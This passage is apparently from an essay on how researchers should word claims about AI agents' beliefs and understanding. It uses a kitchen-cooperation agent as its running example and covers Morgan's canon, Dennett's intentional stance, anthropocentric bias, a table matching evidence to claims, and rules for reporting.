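Morgan's canon is a good starting point because it makes researchers look for simpler explanations. But if they apply it to one result at a time, they may never reject shortcut explanations. Suppose a timer explains how the agent assigns jobs, a second shortcut explains when it takes over, and a third explains how it recovers from a partner swap. A single estimate of the partner's speed could explain all three behaviors and would also predict that they change together, so it may be the simpler explanation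 overall. Morgan later added that the canon doesn't exclude a higher process when there is independent evidence for it. Interventions on the agent's hidden state can provide such evidence.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offers a more permissive standard. *As our daily lives involve ever more sophisticated computers* (Jessica, 2026) describes his three ways of explaining a system. The physical stance explains it by what it is made of, the design stance by what it is for, and the intentional stance by what it believes and wants. Under the intentional stance, "the agent believes its partner is slow" is justified if it helps people predict what the agent will do. The computer scientist John McCarthy similarly defended using mental terms for machines when the same thing would be less convenient to say another way.

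This standard is demanding because a belief that the partner is slow should predict several of the agent's decisions, including some in other kitchens. If those predictions hold, "believes" is a convenient summary of the agent's behaviour, but the word adds nothing if they fail and a five-step timer predicts the behaviour just as well.

However, an observer can predict an agent's behaviour without knowing how the agent produces it. Dennett's standard may justify "believes" as a summary of that behaviour, but the claim that the agent stores and uses an estimate still needs a hidden-state experiment. Jessica also doubts that people can reliably tell when they have slipped from speaking as if a machine had beliefs to assuming that it does.

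Shevlin and Halina (2019), in *Apply rich psychological terms in AI with care*, suggest that some words need more care than others. "Memory" has a separate technical meaning in computing that few people will misread, and "learning" is broad enough to cover machines. "Awareness", "agency" and "theory of mind" need more care because researchers have long disputed which animals have these capacities and how to test for them. Some of these words also have moral implications, since readers may assume that an agent with motives can bear responsibility.

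Shevlin and Halina do not want AI researchers to avoid these subjects. They praise the system of Rabinowitz and colleagues, which passed a false-belief test after training only on the behaviour of other agents. Psychologists would say that the system reads behaviour rather than minds, but Shevlin and Halina think this makes the result valuable, because it shows that reading behaviour can be enough to pass. They also suggest inventing new terms for what machines do. For an agent in the kitchen, "pace estimate" would be more informative than "understanding" and would imply less.

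### The opposite mistake

A researcher can also be too reluctant to credit an agent with a capacity. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) describe two forms of this bias in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*. They argue, citing the philosopher Cameron Buckner, that replacing one bias with another won't make researchers impartial.

An agent can fail a test and still have the capacity being tested. In one study, people outperformed language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in complicated sentences, but only the people had received instructions and practice. When another researcher gave models a few examples first, the models did as well as people or better.

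An agent in the kitchen might similarly estimate its partner's speed well but fail because it keeps bumping into counters. Testing an oracle agent, which is told the partner's speed, helps check for this. If the oracle also fails, the difficulty lies at least partly in something other than estimating that speed.

The second form is dismissing a successful method because people would do it differently. In Millière and Rathkopf's example, a program that has memorised a list of sums can't add, but one that has learned a general method can, even if no human adds that way. In the kitchen, an agent that has memorised a reply to each training partner is like the program that memorised sums. An agent that keeps a running average of pauses in a few of its 128 numbers may have a general method, and it would be wrong to dismiss that method just because it doesn't resemble a person's judgement of a colleague.

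### Matching the sentence to the result

Each result in the table supports the sentence beside it, provided the tester has used the relevant controls. The last column gives another explanation that the tester would have to rule out before making any stronger claim.

| Result | Strongest sentence it supports | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Regret is low with held-out partners | "It performs well with unseen partners." | One policy suits all of them |
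| Regret falls with experience of a partner, and rises and falls again after a swap | "It adapts to its partner." | It reacts only to the latest outcome |
| In matched kitchen states, assignments follow the partner's speed, and a change of style alone has no effect | "It assigns work according to how fast its partner has been." | It times the current pause |
| A probe on single hidden states beats an untrained network and visible cues, with partners new to the probe | "Its hidden state carries information about partner speed." | The information goes unused |
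| Replacing this information with that from a partner of a different speed shifts assignments to suit that partner, with the latest job and pause matched | "It uses an estimate of partner speed to assign work." | The estimate is tied to the kitchen or affects only this decision |
| The same replacement changes several decisions, and the estimate follows the partner to a new kitchen | "It has a model of its partner's speed." | The partner is slow from lack of effort, not ability |

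An agent can satisfy one row without satisfying the rows above it. For example, it could use an estimate of its partner's speed and still perform badly because it cooks badly.

The wording also has to match the measurement. Mon-Williams and colleagues probed averaged hidden states, so their result supports the claim that the average of the agent's hidden states carries information about partner speed. If a tester examines only the best of several training runs, the claim should be about "this agent", not "agents trained this way".

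Saying that the agent "understands its partner" would require evidence about more than speed. The agent would have to distinguish a partner who can't serve quickly from one who isn't trying, as people did in the box-lifting experiment. It would also have to predict how the partner would perform in new conditions, such as with a closer hatch or after practice, and consider what the partner wants and knows, including how the partner might react to losing a job. An agent that did all this would understand its partner in a practical sense, but this would not show that it was aware of doing so.

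### Rules for reporting

1. Name the rival rule that the result excludes, and explain how. "It models its partner" gives a reader nothing to check. "It gave partners their faster job even when both delays were short, which a five-step timer would not do" identifies the alternative and the evidence against it.

2. Show the failures with the successes. In an invented example, the agent reduced its orders to prepare in 414 of 600 episodes with slow preparers and in 96 of 600 with fast ones. These figures, 69% and 16%, tell a reader far more than one impressive clip. They also reveal 186 episodes in which the agent did not respond to a slow partner. If the report includes videos, the researchers should choose the episodes at random and show at least one failure.

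3. Replace every suggestive name with a neutral one before drawing conclusions. If the argument works only when a vector is called "partner model" and not when it is called G0034, the name is doing the work of missing evidence. The researchers can restore the name once the tests justify it.

4. Decide on the wording before seeing the results. Summerfield and colleagues recommend registering plans in advance and working with researchers who expect a different result. Both sides could agree on a sentence for each possible outcome. For a partner swap in the two-type example, they might write "uses more than the last outcome" if the agent ends up assigning the right job clearly more than 80% of the time. If it levels off at 80%, they would write "adapts to its partner, possibly by reacting to the last outcome". If it never recovers, they would write "did not adapt to the new partner within the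 time allowed", which leaves open whether it had an estimate of the old one.
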